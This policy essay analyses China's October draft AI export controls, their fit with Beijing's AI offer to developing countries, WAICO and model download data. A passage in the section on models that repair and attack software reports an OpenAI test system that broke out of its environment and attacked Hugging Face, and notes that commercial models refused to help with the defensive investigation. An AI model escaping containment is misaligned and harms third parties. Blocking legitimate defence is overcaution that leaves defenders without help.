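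The warnings have some weaknesses as evidence. TechRepublic and Il Foglio both drew on the same newspaper report, and neither named or directly quoted a company that gave a warning. Companies also tend to oppose regulation of their own products. But these companies know why foreigners use their models, and they were arguing against a measure that might have let them charge for access to models they now give away. They were concerned about losing customers rather than about the development of poorer countries.

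### What survives the October draft

Critics of the restrictions make three complaints, often together. They say that developing countries will get worse models, that these countries can no longer count on the offer, and that Beijing is doing what it condemns others for doing. The October draft weakens the first complaint a great deal and the other two much less.

The fear of worse models was based mostly on the July reports. A ban on foreign downloads would have left the health ministry with older weights or an online service, but the draft contains no such ban. It would leave published models unrestricted and grant automatic licences for new open ones. Releases have continued from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai released weights within a week of the draft. *China won't stop its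 AI from going global* also found little sign that ordinary users would lose access. A ministry could still suffer a material loss if it wants to install a closed model, or one trained on sensitive data, on its own servers.

Even if a leading Chinese model stayed closed next year, the export rules might not be the reason. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thinks it probably did so for business reasons. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Fedasiuk's prediction could therefore come true even if the commerce ministry never refused a release.

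The draft rules still damage China's credibility, because the damage comes from the licence requirement itself. No Chinese official seems to have promised that the best models would always be open, but users inferred it from nearly two years of releases. The commerce ministry could restore some confidence in the final rules by listing the grounds for refusal and setting a short deadline for decisions. A long record of prompt approvals would also help, but there won't be one when governments choose models in 2027.

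The charge of inconsistency is partly right. Xi had objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington told Semafor that Beijing opposes "imposing technological barriers". The commerce ministry then justified its controls partly on security grounds. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) called the draft a "necessary step" to protect national security, and cited Chinese analysts who said it would not hinder technological exchange.

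But Xi did not object to every security measure, and a ban on exporting tools that write malicious code is hardly an overstretch. AsiaOne reports that the ministry gave such tools as an example of the misuse it wanted to prevent. His speech is harder to reconcile with the limits on transferring valuable models to foreign companies and the promise of easier exports to members of WAICO, an organisation that China leads. That promise is a milder version of the Trump administration's preference, reported by Semafor, for sharing American AI with countries it considers trusted allies.

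Washington has faced a similar charge. IAPP relayed a warning that forcing Anthropic to cut off foreign users "may undercut the very pitch" an American programme was making abroad. The inconsistency alone does not take a model away from a clinic in either case. It probably does more damage to China's offer, because Semafor read the unspoken message in Geneva as being that China could be "the more reliable partner".

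## The case that the restrictions and the offer are compatible

Beijing tells its critics that poorer countries could keep using nearly all the Chinese AI they use now. A commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), said "the vast majority will remain freely exportable". The health ministry could still download published models and use restricted ones online, and new open models would need only a simplified approval. This defence is largely right for a chatbot that answers nurses' questions. It is weaker for models that could also help attackers, and much of it depends on what the commerce ministry means by an automatic licence.

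### Beijing's defence of the draft

The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it "does not target any specific country, region or entity". Ren Qing, a partner at the Beijing firm Global Law Office, told China Daily that the additions cover only core, foundational and advanced technologies, and so would not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. Yuyuan Tantian noted that the ministry's Q&A gives more detail on what the rules don't control than on what they do. The account took this as a sign that the ministry wants to draw boundaries rather than hold back exports. That may be so, but the ministry would probably have written much the same Q&A if it simply expected foreign criticism.

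Cui Fan, a trade scholar at Beijing's University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all regularly manage technology exports. He is right, and this is a good reply to claims that the draft restrictions are illegitimate. It is a weaker defense of the development offer, because part of the offer's appeal was that China would behave differently from the United States.

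Yuyuan Tantian tries to restore that difference. It accuses Washington of sorting countries, citing the AI diffusion framework of January 2025, which would have controlled advanced chips and some model weights by destination. (The Trump administration dropped it that May.) It also criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coalition of democracies that would control the AI supply chain. It argues that China instead sorts technologies, by measurable criteria that are the same for every country. If Beijing kept to this, Zambia and Germany would face the same rule, which would be valuable to a government that doesn't want its access to AI to depend on its foreign policy.

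The draft doesn't treat all countries entirely alike. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with exports, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Exporters who register under the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026) must name the recipient, the destination country, and the technology's intended use and expected value. If officials ask for the same details when they decide on ordinary licences, they could favour friendly countries. They could hardly do this with an open release, because it reaches every country at once.

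### Why Beijing wants controls

The commerce ministry's first stated reason for the AI controls is safety. In the Q&A, its spokesperson said that attackers could use AI that writes and mutates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. Non-state groups that obtained such tools could endanger other countries as well as China. The spokesperson said the controls should help keep AI under human control, as Xi had urged in Shanghai.

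Foreign analysts had already connected the early July talks to fears about hacking. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls on chip sales to China, compared the talks with US restrictions imposed in June on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), Washington imposed those restrictions because of the models' hacking capabilities. Mythos can reportedly find software vulnerabilities very quickly. But FDD reports that state-aligned Chinese security firms had called for domestic "Mythos-class" models, and that Z.ai had released products with similar capabilities. Beijing seems to want such models but to worry about who else will have them.

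Open weights make this worry more serious because nobody can recall them once they are released. Kendra Schaefer suggested on the Trivium China Podcast in July that Beijing would fear attacks on Chinese infrastructure by people using a Chinese model, including people inside China. It would also fear being blamed if someone used such a model to attack another country.

Beijing's other main reason is to keep valuable technology. Cui told Global Times that regular updates to the catalogue would help stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. He complained that some countries restrict Chinese research while forcing China, directly or indirectly, to hand over technology. Yuyuan Tantian says the system would let officials find and stop sensitive transfers that companies disguise as commercial cooperation. Schaefer traces this concern to the Manus case. After that case,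 she expected regulators to give themselves more ways to refuse deals.

Restrictions meant to keep technology in China are easier to reconcile with the development offer than restrictions motivated by safety. A buyer such as Meta wants a company's staff, its unpublished methods and ownership of the product, while the health ministry wants only a model that works. Rules against takeovers and private transfers would hardly affect the ministry unless it wanted to install a closed model on its own servers. Safety controls threaten the offer more directly, because officials who worry about misuse have most reason to fear weights that anyone can download.

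### Sharing what is useful, holding back what is dangerous

A government can offer a technology to the world and keep its most dangerous parts at home. In medicine, the October draft would prohibit exports of certain technologies involving pathogens, but the ministry promises automatic licences for restricted biomedical technologies needed in public health emergencies or humanitarian relief. Few people would call China inconsistent for sending vaccines abroad while refusing to export pathogen technology. Clinics don't need programs that generate malware, so Beijing can make the same argument about AI.

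The draft supports this argument because it treats open releases more leniently than private transfers of closed models. A government that wanted to end the offer would have started by restricting free downloads. According to the Asia Society report, the leaders of Chinese AI labs said in July that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. They may have been reluctant to complain about their government to foreign visitors, and the report suggests that the consensus in favour of open weights may be less durable than they believe.

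Yuyuan Tantian goes further and argues that openness makes AI safer. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for risks takes far less computing power. Once the weights are public, universities and government departments in other countries can reproduce safety problems and build tools to deal with them. The health ministry could have a local university examine a model before nurses relied on it. But if the university found a serious flaw, nobody could withdraw the copies that attackers already had.

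A bigger difficulty for the argument is that the draft sorts most general-purpose models by how advanced they are, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are. Its tests for large models are based on computation, parameter count and leaderboard rank. An executive at a solar company told Global Times that the approach meant "fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones". The commerce ministry's promise to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue follows the same principle. A model below the size limits could be exported freely once it dropped out of the global top ten, even though its ability to write malware would be unchanged.

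This makes some sense, because the danger of a hacking tool depends on the defences it meets. By the time a model drops out of the top ten, software companies will have used better models to find and fix many of the flaws it could exploit. But the fixes only protect users who install them. A rural hospital running software from 2016 might be as vulnerable to the twentieth-best model as to the best.

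### A model that can both repair and attack software

An incident in July shows why useful and dangerous models are hard to separate. OpenAI was testing an AI system with its safeguards lowered when the system broke out of the test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Schaefer, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an attacker from a company defending itself. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu.

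A health ministry whose hospitals were under cyberattack might need a model like GLM-5.2 for the same reason. It could run the model on its own machines, show it the attacker's code and get answers without persuading a foreign provider of its good intentions. The same qualities would help an attacker just as much.

Suppose Zhipu wanted to publish a successor to GLM-5.3 that was much better at finding and exploiting security holes. Officials could treat it as a large model that qualifies for an automatic licence, as a restricted tool for finding vulnerabilities, or as prohibited technology for generating malicious code. EconoTimes pointed out this overlap when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. That release is mild evidence that officials don't read the proposed ban broadly, although the ban is not yet in force.

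None of these classes separates a model's ability to repair software from its ability to attack software, because both come from the same weights. Officials could instead look at the intended use, as the draft does for agents in defence and government work. That is feasible with a known customer, but a developer who publishes weights does not know who will download them. Requiring the model to refuse harmful requests would not help much either, since people who have the weights can often train the refusals away.

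Delaying the release of the weights might work better. In July, Schaefer guessed that Beijing would let people use a new model online at once but hold back the weights until the model passed a security assessment or another approval process. In the meantime, the developer could watch for misuse on its own servers, and software companies could use the model to repair their products. The draft would allow something like this, because it requires a licence for publishing the weights but not for online use. The health ministry would get the weights a few months late, which is a small drawback if its hospitals are safer as a result.

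Beijing must choose between approving every open release automatically and examining each model first, a choice its defenders tend to overlook. With automatic approval, the licence would do almost nothing to keep a dangerous model from spreading. Examining each model might improve safety, but foreign users could no longer assume that a release would go ahead.

### What an automatic licence means

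Chinese trade law has used automatic licences mainly to monitor trade. The Foreign Trade Law of 2004 let the commerce ministry require them for some goods that companies were otherwise free to import or export. A company had to apply before clearing customs, and the ministry had to grant the licence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on import licensing similarly defines automatic licensing as a system in which the authorities approve every application, and gives them at most ten working days to do so. If the term keeps this meaning, the ministry could not refuse a licence for an open release that qualified.

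But the 2004 provision was for freely traded goods, and the draft would use automatic licences for restricted technologies. Announcement No. 48 cites China's regulations on technology imports and exports as part of its legal basis, and those regulations have long set out a slower procedure for restricted exports, under which officials can refuse an application. A company first asks for permission to negotiate, which officials have 30 working days to consider. It then signs a contract and applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days.

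This procedure makes little sense for an open release, which has no foreign partner or contract. The ministry will therefore need a separate procedure, which it has not yet published. Its spokesperson did not say whether officials could refuse an automatic licence, and the promise that companies could "basically" export as soon as they reported leaves room for exceptions. Announcement No. 48 also invited comments on the simplified measures, so they could still change before the catalogue becomes final. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, has said that much depends on implementation.

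The commerce ministry's record gives some reason for concern. In July, before the draft came out, Schaefer said she could "almost guarantee" that model releases would slow down if the ministry got involved. She said its export licences for rare earths had run late even when China's leaders, the ministry, the seller and the buyer all wanted the deal to go smoothly. The process for approving data transfers out of China, which a different regulator handles, was confused for two and a half years because officials had orders to approve only safe data but no good definition of it, and nobody wanted to be responsible for approving a major security risk. Schaefer expected the same trouble with AI, because the ministry has no expertise in AI safety and experts don't agree on what makes a model safe.

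In both of her examples, officials had to judge each case. An automatic licence should remove that step, which was the main cause of the delays. The first registrations under the interim rule were also quick. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed theirs within six days. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since registration involves no approval.

The effect of a delay would depend on its length. If the ministry followed the ordinary timetable and took all 45 working days, a release would come nine weeks late. An open model that would have been six months behind the best closed ones would then be about eight months behind, which most users could accept. A delay of two and a half years, as with the data rules, would make the model hardly worth publishing.

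### Competitiveness, security and control

Schaefer describes Beijing as balancing three concerns: the competitiveness of Chinese models, their security risks, and the state's ability to control where they go. She argues that competitiveness favours openness, because companies all over the world want cheap AI they can control themselves and Chinese developers are almost the only ones who supply it. She expects the demand to last longest in the Global South, where start-ups and public institutions have less money. A permanent ban on exporting open models would mean giving up "the most momentum China has ever gained".

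China gains from having foreign users, which is perhaps the best reason to believe that the restrictions and the offer can coexist. This gives China a reason to keep publishing models that doesn't depend on generosity or on any promise made in Geneva. The health ministry can trust that interest more than a speech, at least while it lasts.

FDD describes a simpler conflict, between an open-source strategy meant to spread Chinese AI widely and the dangers of the most advanced models. That conflict gets worse as models improve, because each release is more useful to both developers and attackers. FDD also argues that sudden American restrictions, withdrawn three weeks later, reduced trust and drove more American firms to Chinese models. It wants Washington to agree in advance on a standard way of sharing advanced models with allies. By the same reasoning, a published rule with numerical limits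 should harm China's offer less than abruptly cutting off the same models, provided that officials stick to the rule.

The restrictions and the offer might not remain compatible. Schaefer worries that Beijing could decide to keep too much technology at home. She compares this with its decision to hold back purchases of Nvidia chips to promote self-sufficiency, even though Washington had approved the sales and Chinese AI companies were asking for as many chips as they could get. She also thinks that a major cyberattack or accident could lead both China and the United States to allow no releases without approval. If that happened, the commerce ministry would already have a licensing system for open models, and could start refusing licences much sooner than it could set up new controls.

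## The case that the offer serves Chinese influence

Some critics doubt that China's offer was ever mainly about development. They see free models as a way to win customers, shape technical standards and gather diplomatic support. If they are right, export restrictions are consistent with the offer, because China would share models only as far as doing so served its interests. The critics are probably right about much of the motive. Their warning that downloaded models will make poorer countries dependent on China is less convincing, and the programmes Beijing has set up alongside the models were still small in late 2026.

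### The dependency argument

A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that China's AI diplomacy follows a familiar pattern of "initial promises of partnership that give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and on inferior Chinese technical standards.

Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the offer to give Beijing "lasting political leverage" over partner governments. His example is Indonesia, which traditionally avoids taking sides between Washington and Beijing but quickly endorsed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Alibaba and another Chinese company, JD.com, have invested heavily in Indonesia's largest e-commerce platforms, and Huawei dominates its 5G network. Cronin argues that Beijing can now add AI services and governance institutions to this commercial presence.

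The health ministry with the nurses' chatbot might download a free Chinese model and run it on a cheap cloud service from a Chinese company. Engineers would build the clinics' software around that company's tools, and patient records would accumulate on its servers. After a few years, moving would cost more than staying. The company could then raise its prices, and Beijing could ask the ministry's government for a favour at the United Nations. This is plausible, but the free model is only the first step, and the dependence comes from the cloud service, the tools and the stored records.

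There is good evidence that commercial interests drive much of the openness. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at Asia Society, reported after the Shanghai conference that chatbots and other text services earn Chinese labs little at home. Foreign demand has become their main source of growth, and a rising share of their revenue comes from abroad. But this motive belongs mostly to companies, while the State Department and Cronin are worried about the Chinese government.

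Others concentrate on Beijing's political aims. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, argues that China spreads its models to present itself as the leader in setting AI norms. In Australia, The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* warns poorer countries not to be fooled by Xi's speech. It calls his complaint about overstretching national security "particularly rich", because Beijing itself treats trade, data and access to rare earths as security matters.

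### Why motive still matters

One reply is that developing countries can benefit from the offer whatever China's motive. If the chatbot helps a nurse give a child the right dose of a malaria drug, the child benefits just as much even if Beijing was hoping for a vote in Geneva. Companies and governments do many useful things for selfish reasons. The health ministry, for example, presumably buys its vaccines from firms that want to make money.

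A ministry that uses China's open models benefits from them today, but it also needs to guess what China will do next. If China shares models to win users, it may stop once it has enough users or another goal matters more.

The October draft is lenient towards open releases and stricter about private transfers. This fits the influence view, but Beijing would have written much the same rules if it sincerely wanted to help poorer countries and also worried about takeovers, so their general shape doesn't show which motive is stronger.

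The commerce ministry's promise of easier exports to WAICO members is stronger evidence that the offer serves Chinese influence. It favours countries that have joined an organisation China leads, whereas a programme designed purely for development would presumably give priority to the countries that need help most. The preference has value only because other countries face a stricter rule. Restrictions can add to Beijing's influence in this way, but not where developers publish their weights for everyone.

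### Solar panels, ports and phone networks

Semafor compares the offer with China's exports of cheap solar panels and electric cars, which set de facto industry standards and helped Chinese companies dominate those markets. It also contrasts the offer with the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has spent more than a decade building ports, railways and telecom networks in developing countries. It calls the new approach "token diplomacy" because China now supplies AI tokens instead.

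The solar comparison is a weaker argument against the offer than it seems. Buyers of Chinese panels got cheap electricity, and the main losers were manufacturers elsewhere who couldn't match the price. A panel on a clinic's roof keeps working whatever Beijing decides, and the clinic depends on China only when it needs a replacement. Downloaded model weights also keep working, but a model goes out of date much faster than a solar panel.

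Chinese solar companies, however, sell panels but keep much of the knowledge of how to make them, and the October draft would put more of that knowledge under export control. An AI developer that publishes its weights gives away what a solar company would keep. The nearest AI equivalent to selling panels would be to sell answers over the internet and keep the weights in China. If Beijing came to treat AI as it treats solar power, it would therefore restrict downloads and encourage online use, roughly as the July reports suggested. "Token diplomacy" would be a good name for that arrangement, but it fits the present offer less well because a ministry that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need tokens from China.

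The Belt and Road comparison raises the fear of being tied to a lender or supplier for decades. Some Chinese participants in the Shanghai discussions seem to know that the Belt and Road name has become a burden. According to Graylin, they were willing to invest with the United States in AI infrastructure for poorer countries, but wanted a new brand other than the Belt and Road or the Marshall Plan.

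A downloaded model binds its user much less than a port or a phone network does. A government that borrows to build a port must repay the loan even if few ships come, and it can't exchange the port for a different one. A telecom operator that wants to replace its supplier may have to send crews to thousands of towers. A health ministry that uses a downloaded model can try a competing one on the servers it already has.

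To switch models, the engineers would still have to adapt and test the new one. But suppose the ministry has collected 20,000 questions from nurses, with answers that doctors have checked. That file may have cost more than any other part of the project, and the ministry can use it to train and test the next model, whoever makes it. If the file is stored on a foreign company's cloud in a format that only the company's tools can read, the ministry will find it harder to switch.

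Reliance on China for one technology need not carry over to another. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, Semafor reports, yet the head of the country's ICT Commission is developing a national AI model that start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American models. This is only one country's experience so far, and Cronin could answer that the pressure comes later.

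The dependency argument is therefore weaker against open weights than against the services that might replace them. If Beijing limited downloads and offered online access or Chinese-run servers instead, foreign users would depend on China more than they do now, so critics who fear dependency should want Beijing to keep publishing weights.

### Chinese firms and UN standards

Critics have firmer evidence on technical standards. According to Semafor, Chinese companies have helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, and many developing countries have adopted them. Such standards probably matter most in countries with few specialists, where a regulator is more likely to adopt an international standard than write its own. When the police buy cameras that meet the standard, the companies that helped write it already have a suitable product.

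Semafor's other example is more reassuring. Beijing led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving after a workshop in Shanghai, but all the major car-making countries supported the rules. China seems to have gained influence there by doing much of the work and producing a text its competitors could accept.

AI models and agents could offer similar opportunities. At the July conference, China issued an initiative on how agents from different makers should connect with and trust one another, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. If agents become common in government offices, whoever settles those technical details early could have an advantage for years. The economic planning agency's action plan, issued at the same event, includes joint work on AI standards. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) raised a concern about political norms as well, warning that exported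 models and WAICO could spread the idea that censorship is part of AI safety.

Free models could help China in these negotiations, because engineers who know Chinese models may be more open to Chinese proposals. But the connection is weak, since China influenced the standards for cameras and cars without giving either away, and its delegates could keep drafting texts even if China stopped releasing its best models abroad.

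### What China has put in place besides models

An offer meant mainly for development should bring money, trained people and working projects, while one meant only for influence might bring many meetings and signatures but little practical help. The table compares what each programme promised with what it had produced by late 2026.

| Programme | Promised | Produced by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, 2024 | More international help with AI skills | Adoption by consensus |
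| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, 2024 | Ten Chinese actions in five areas | Workshops and a progress report |
| Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, 2024 | Cooperation and dialogue | Events and seminars |
| WAICO, 2026 | A permanent organisation in Shanghai | 38 founding members and China's ratification |
| Training, 2026 | 5,000 places over five years | A week-long workshop for people from over 30 countries |
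| Regional AI centres, 2026 | Centres for six groups of countries | No opening mentioned in the foreign ministry's October and November remarks |
| Weather-warning system, 2026 | Use in 30 countries | Delivery of a new version to Djibouti |

The official announcements give the numbers of training places, centres and countries, but no sums of money. China presumably pays for the training places, and somebody must pay for the centres, but without budgets a government can't tell which promises Beijing has funded.

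The UN resolution was a diplomatic success. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to a November commentary in the state newspaper Guangming Daily. But General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and this one did not require China or anyone else to spend money.

*Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024) describes how Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the Action Plan that September at a meeting in New York that China organised with Zambia. The plan covers infrastructure, industry, training, data and security, and Global Times reported that it listed ten actions for China to take. In October 2026, China published a progress report. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the report described results and practical cases, but he gave no figures in the remarks that China News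 Service published. He quoted the report's principle that access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal. By that standard, a list of downloads or meetings would not be enough to show that the plan had succeeded.

China and Zambia co-chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which is separate from the Group of Friends of Global Governance that met in Geneva. Co-chairing gives Zambia a more prominent role than it would probably have in a body run from Washington or Brussels. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted eighty countries and UN entities in the capacity-building group and said that it hosts events and seminars, which can lead to projects but are not projects themselves.

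### The training places

The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight per country if China spread them evenly over 130 developing countries. Eight well-trained engineers could make a difference to a small health ministry but would do little for a country the size of Nigeria. The effect also depends on the type of training, which could be anything from a week of lectures to a degree.

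China first acted on the pledge with a workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September. The foreign ministry said China held it to carry out Xi's promise without delay, Legal Daily reported. But the business news outlet Yicai called it the fourth workshop of its kind, so Beijing was at least partly counting an existing programme towards a new promise. Participants from more than 30 countries spent the week in discussions and visits. If each country sent three people, China would need about eleven workshops of that size every year to fill 1,000 places.

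At the opening, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that capacity-building should be less about one-sided giving than about helping developing countries gain the basic ability to develop AI themselves. That is a sensible aim, but a week is too short to learn to train a large model, or even to adapt one properly. A short course can teach officials what to ask a supplier and help China's foreign ministry get to know them.

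### BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union

In July, Xi also promised AI application centres for ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Regional centres make sense for small countries, which could share one that none of them could afford alone. They also let China announce cooperation with most of the developing world at once. Either a two-person office or a facility with its own servers would count as an application centre, so the promise means little until Beijing says what the centres will contain.

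The weather-warning system, which China calls Mazu after a sea goddess, is a more specific offer. Xi promised to bring it to 30 countries, and during the conference China formally handed over version 2.0 of the system for Djibouti, Xinhua reported. A warning system is probably more useful to Djibouti than access to one of the world's most capable language models. The October draft would also be unlikely to affect such a specialised tool, unless China had trained it on sensitive data. If China delivered working systems to the other 29 countries, part of its offer would not depend on open models.

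### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the most ambitious of these projects. It is also the hardest to judge, because it had not started regular work by late 2026. China proposed it in July 2025 but failed to get formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the evening before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

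The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Cuba. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. The Chatham House commentary *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing planned to expand the membership greatly.

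China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said China was the first member to ratify it. The other 37 had therefore signed but not yet ratified, which is normal for a treaty less than four months old.

The foreign ministry's account of the ceremony, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its objectives include wider cooperation and better access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. These goals do not establish whether WAICO can set binding rules or pay for a computing centre. In May, Carnegie called its functions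 unclear. In November, Guo still spoke of making the organisation operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building. Neither he nor the Guangming Daily commentary mentioned a budget, a staff or a first project.

Graylin describes two readings of WAICO. In the competitive reading, China built a parallel institution to set standards and lock in dependence before the UN could agree on anything binding, and the absence of Western democracies was part of the plan. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

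On the complementary reading, WAICO would do much the same work as the UN. Its agenda is close to that of the Global Fund for AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed to support skills, data and affordable computing. Guterres also attended the signing. Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about WAICO's substance, so he wants other countries to engage with the organization.

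His judgement about intent seems fair. It is too early to say much about substance, because WAICO's agenda is so far a list of subjects. Graylin himself named its first substantive work programme as something to watch. The complementary reading will be much more convincing if that programme pays for servers in Togo than if it consists of conferences and joint statements.

### Kyle Chan's criticism

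Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology in the newsletter High Capacity, thinks Beijing is trying to be the Android to America's Apple. Google lets other phone makers use Android freely, while Apple keeps its system for its own phones. But Semafor quoted Chan in July as writing that China's moves are symbolically significant, though its "AI diplomacy efforts don't have much substance".

Most of what has happened since supports him. The Peking University workshop continued an older series, WAICO is still preparing to start work, and the foreign ministry has published many more aims than results. The best evidence against him is the weather system in Djibouti and the speed with which China ratified the WAICO agreement. Guangming Daily cites that speed as proof that WAICO is not for show, but ratification was entirely within Beijing's control and required little of it.

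It would be unfair to expect much more within five months. New international organisations usually take years to hire staff and agree on a budget, and China has until 2031 to fill the training places. The Action Plan is a better test because it is two years old, but outsiders can't tell from the foreign ministry's public summary how many of the ten actions China has completed.

Chan's criticism also weakens the argument made by Cronin and the State Department. Seminars and a week in Beijing don't create lasting political leverage, and if China's programmes offer as little as Chan thinks, few governments depend on them. The stronger argument that governments depend on China is based on Huawei's networks and other infrastructure that came before the AI offer.

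But thin programmes can still win diplomatic support, which costs China much less money than development would. More than 140 countries co-sponsored its resolution, and 38 joined an organisation before it had a published work programme. Joining also requires little of members, which can sign in Shanghai and still buy American AI. Beijing has gained a large audience for its views on AI governance, but it has not yet shown that these countries would support it if that meant losing money or American goodwill.

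### What restricting the models would cost Beijing

The models are the only part of the offer that poorer countries already use on a large scale. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads, according to a South China Morning Post figure cited by Chatham House. The number of users in poorer countries must be much smaller, since one developer may download a model many times and many users are in rich countries. China's training pledge, by comparison, would reach about 1,000 people a year.

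Restrictions on models would therefore hurt Beijing more than they would if the rest of the offer were strong. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would win little support without impressive models, and that limits on downloading their weights would make them less appealing. If a health ministry could no longer get new Chinese weights, a workshop place and a seat in Shanghai would do little to make up for the loss.

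Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, wrote in the Asia Society report that whether future Chinese AI takes the form of open weights is "almost beside the point". In her view, China has made a longer-term commitment to share the know-how, infrastructure and resources that others need to build and run their own AI. If China did share these, a licence requirement for its largest models would matter much less.

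So far, though, China has shared little of this through its official programmes. Computing power would probably be the most useful addition. The July action plan promises affordable computing services for developing countries, but Science and Technology Daily's summary lists no countries, amounts or dates. Chinese-run computing centres would make the offer less dependent on open weights. They would also strengthen the State Department's warning, because a ministry can replace a downloaded model much more easily than the servers it runs on.

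## Whether lower-income countries need China's largest models

The most downloaded Chinese models have a few billion parameters each, hundreds of times fewer than the size limit in the October draft. A poor country that uses models like these could do without China's largest releases, at least for a while. Smaller models seem to be enough for most chatbots and translation tools, but they are less adequate for scientific research and for long tasks that AI agents carry out on their own.

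### Chatbot use by country

The best figures on use by country come from Microsoft, an American competitor of DeepSeek. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the chatbot being free and needing no credit card, and to promotion by Huawei and others through partnerships and telecom services. Some users may not have chosen DeepSeek, since ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that in many places its popularity coincided with its being the default chatbot on Chinese phones.

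Even if a Chinese model has a large share of the AI users in a lower-income country, few people may be using it. Early in 2026, only 10.1% of working-age Nigerians and 8.7% of Kenyans used generative AI, according to Microsoft estimates reported by the news site iAfrica. In Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia the figure was below 8%, compared with 27.5% across the Global North. If DeepSeek had 15% of the users in a country where 8% of working-age people used AI, about one working-age person in 80 would be using it.

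Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. It starts from anonymous usage data and adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. Because the data come from Microsoft's own products, which are more common on computers than on phones, the estimates depend heavily on these adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone.

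Microsoft's DeepSeek figures probably reflect use of the chatbot much more than use of downloaded weights. If the health ministry ran its nurses' chatbot on a downloaded Qwen model, the nurses would probably not be counted as users of a Chinese model. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much poorer countries rely on open weights. But they show that one popular way of using Chinese AI is through an app, which the October draft would not restrict.

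### Downloads by size

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, has better data on model size. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that its users downloaded Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters more than 750 million times in 2025. The draft would not affect these models even if they were larger, because Alibaba already made them public in 2024.

Newer and larger models attracted far fewer downloads. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked 15 notable releases from mid-June to mid-July 2026, ranging from 0.56 billion to 952 billion parameters. Together they had 4.3 million downloads in 30 days, whereas the small Qwen2.5 models had averaged about 62 million a month in 2025. All 15 had less than half the 2 trillion parameters that would trigger the draft's size test. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is above that limit, with about 2.4 trillion, according to the Japanese company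 TIMEWELL. According to a Hugging Face post quoted in traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), the leading models were growing but small ones still dominated practical use.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use, however. A server that fetches the same model every time it restarts can add hundreds to the count, while a ministry that downloads a model once adds one, even if it uses that copy to serve a thousand clinics. Small models are also easy to try, so students and automated tests probably account for many of their downloads. The website GReverse reports that the 200 most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads on the platform, so a few popular small models could dominate the totals. Since one copy of a large model may serve many more people than one copy of a small model, the difference in use is probably smaller than the difference in downloads.

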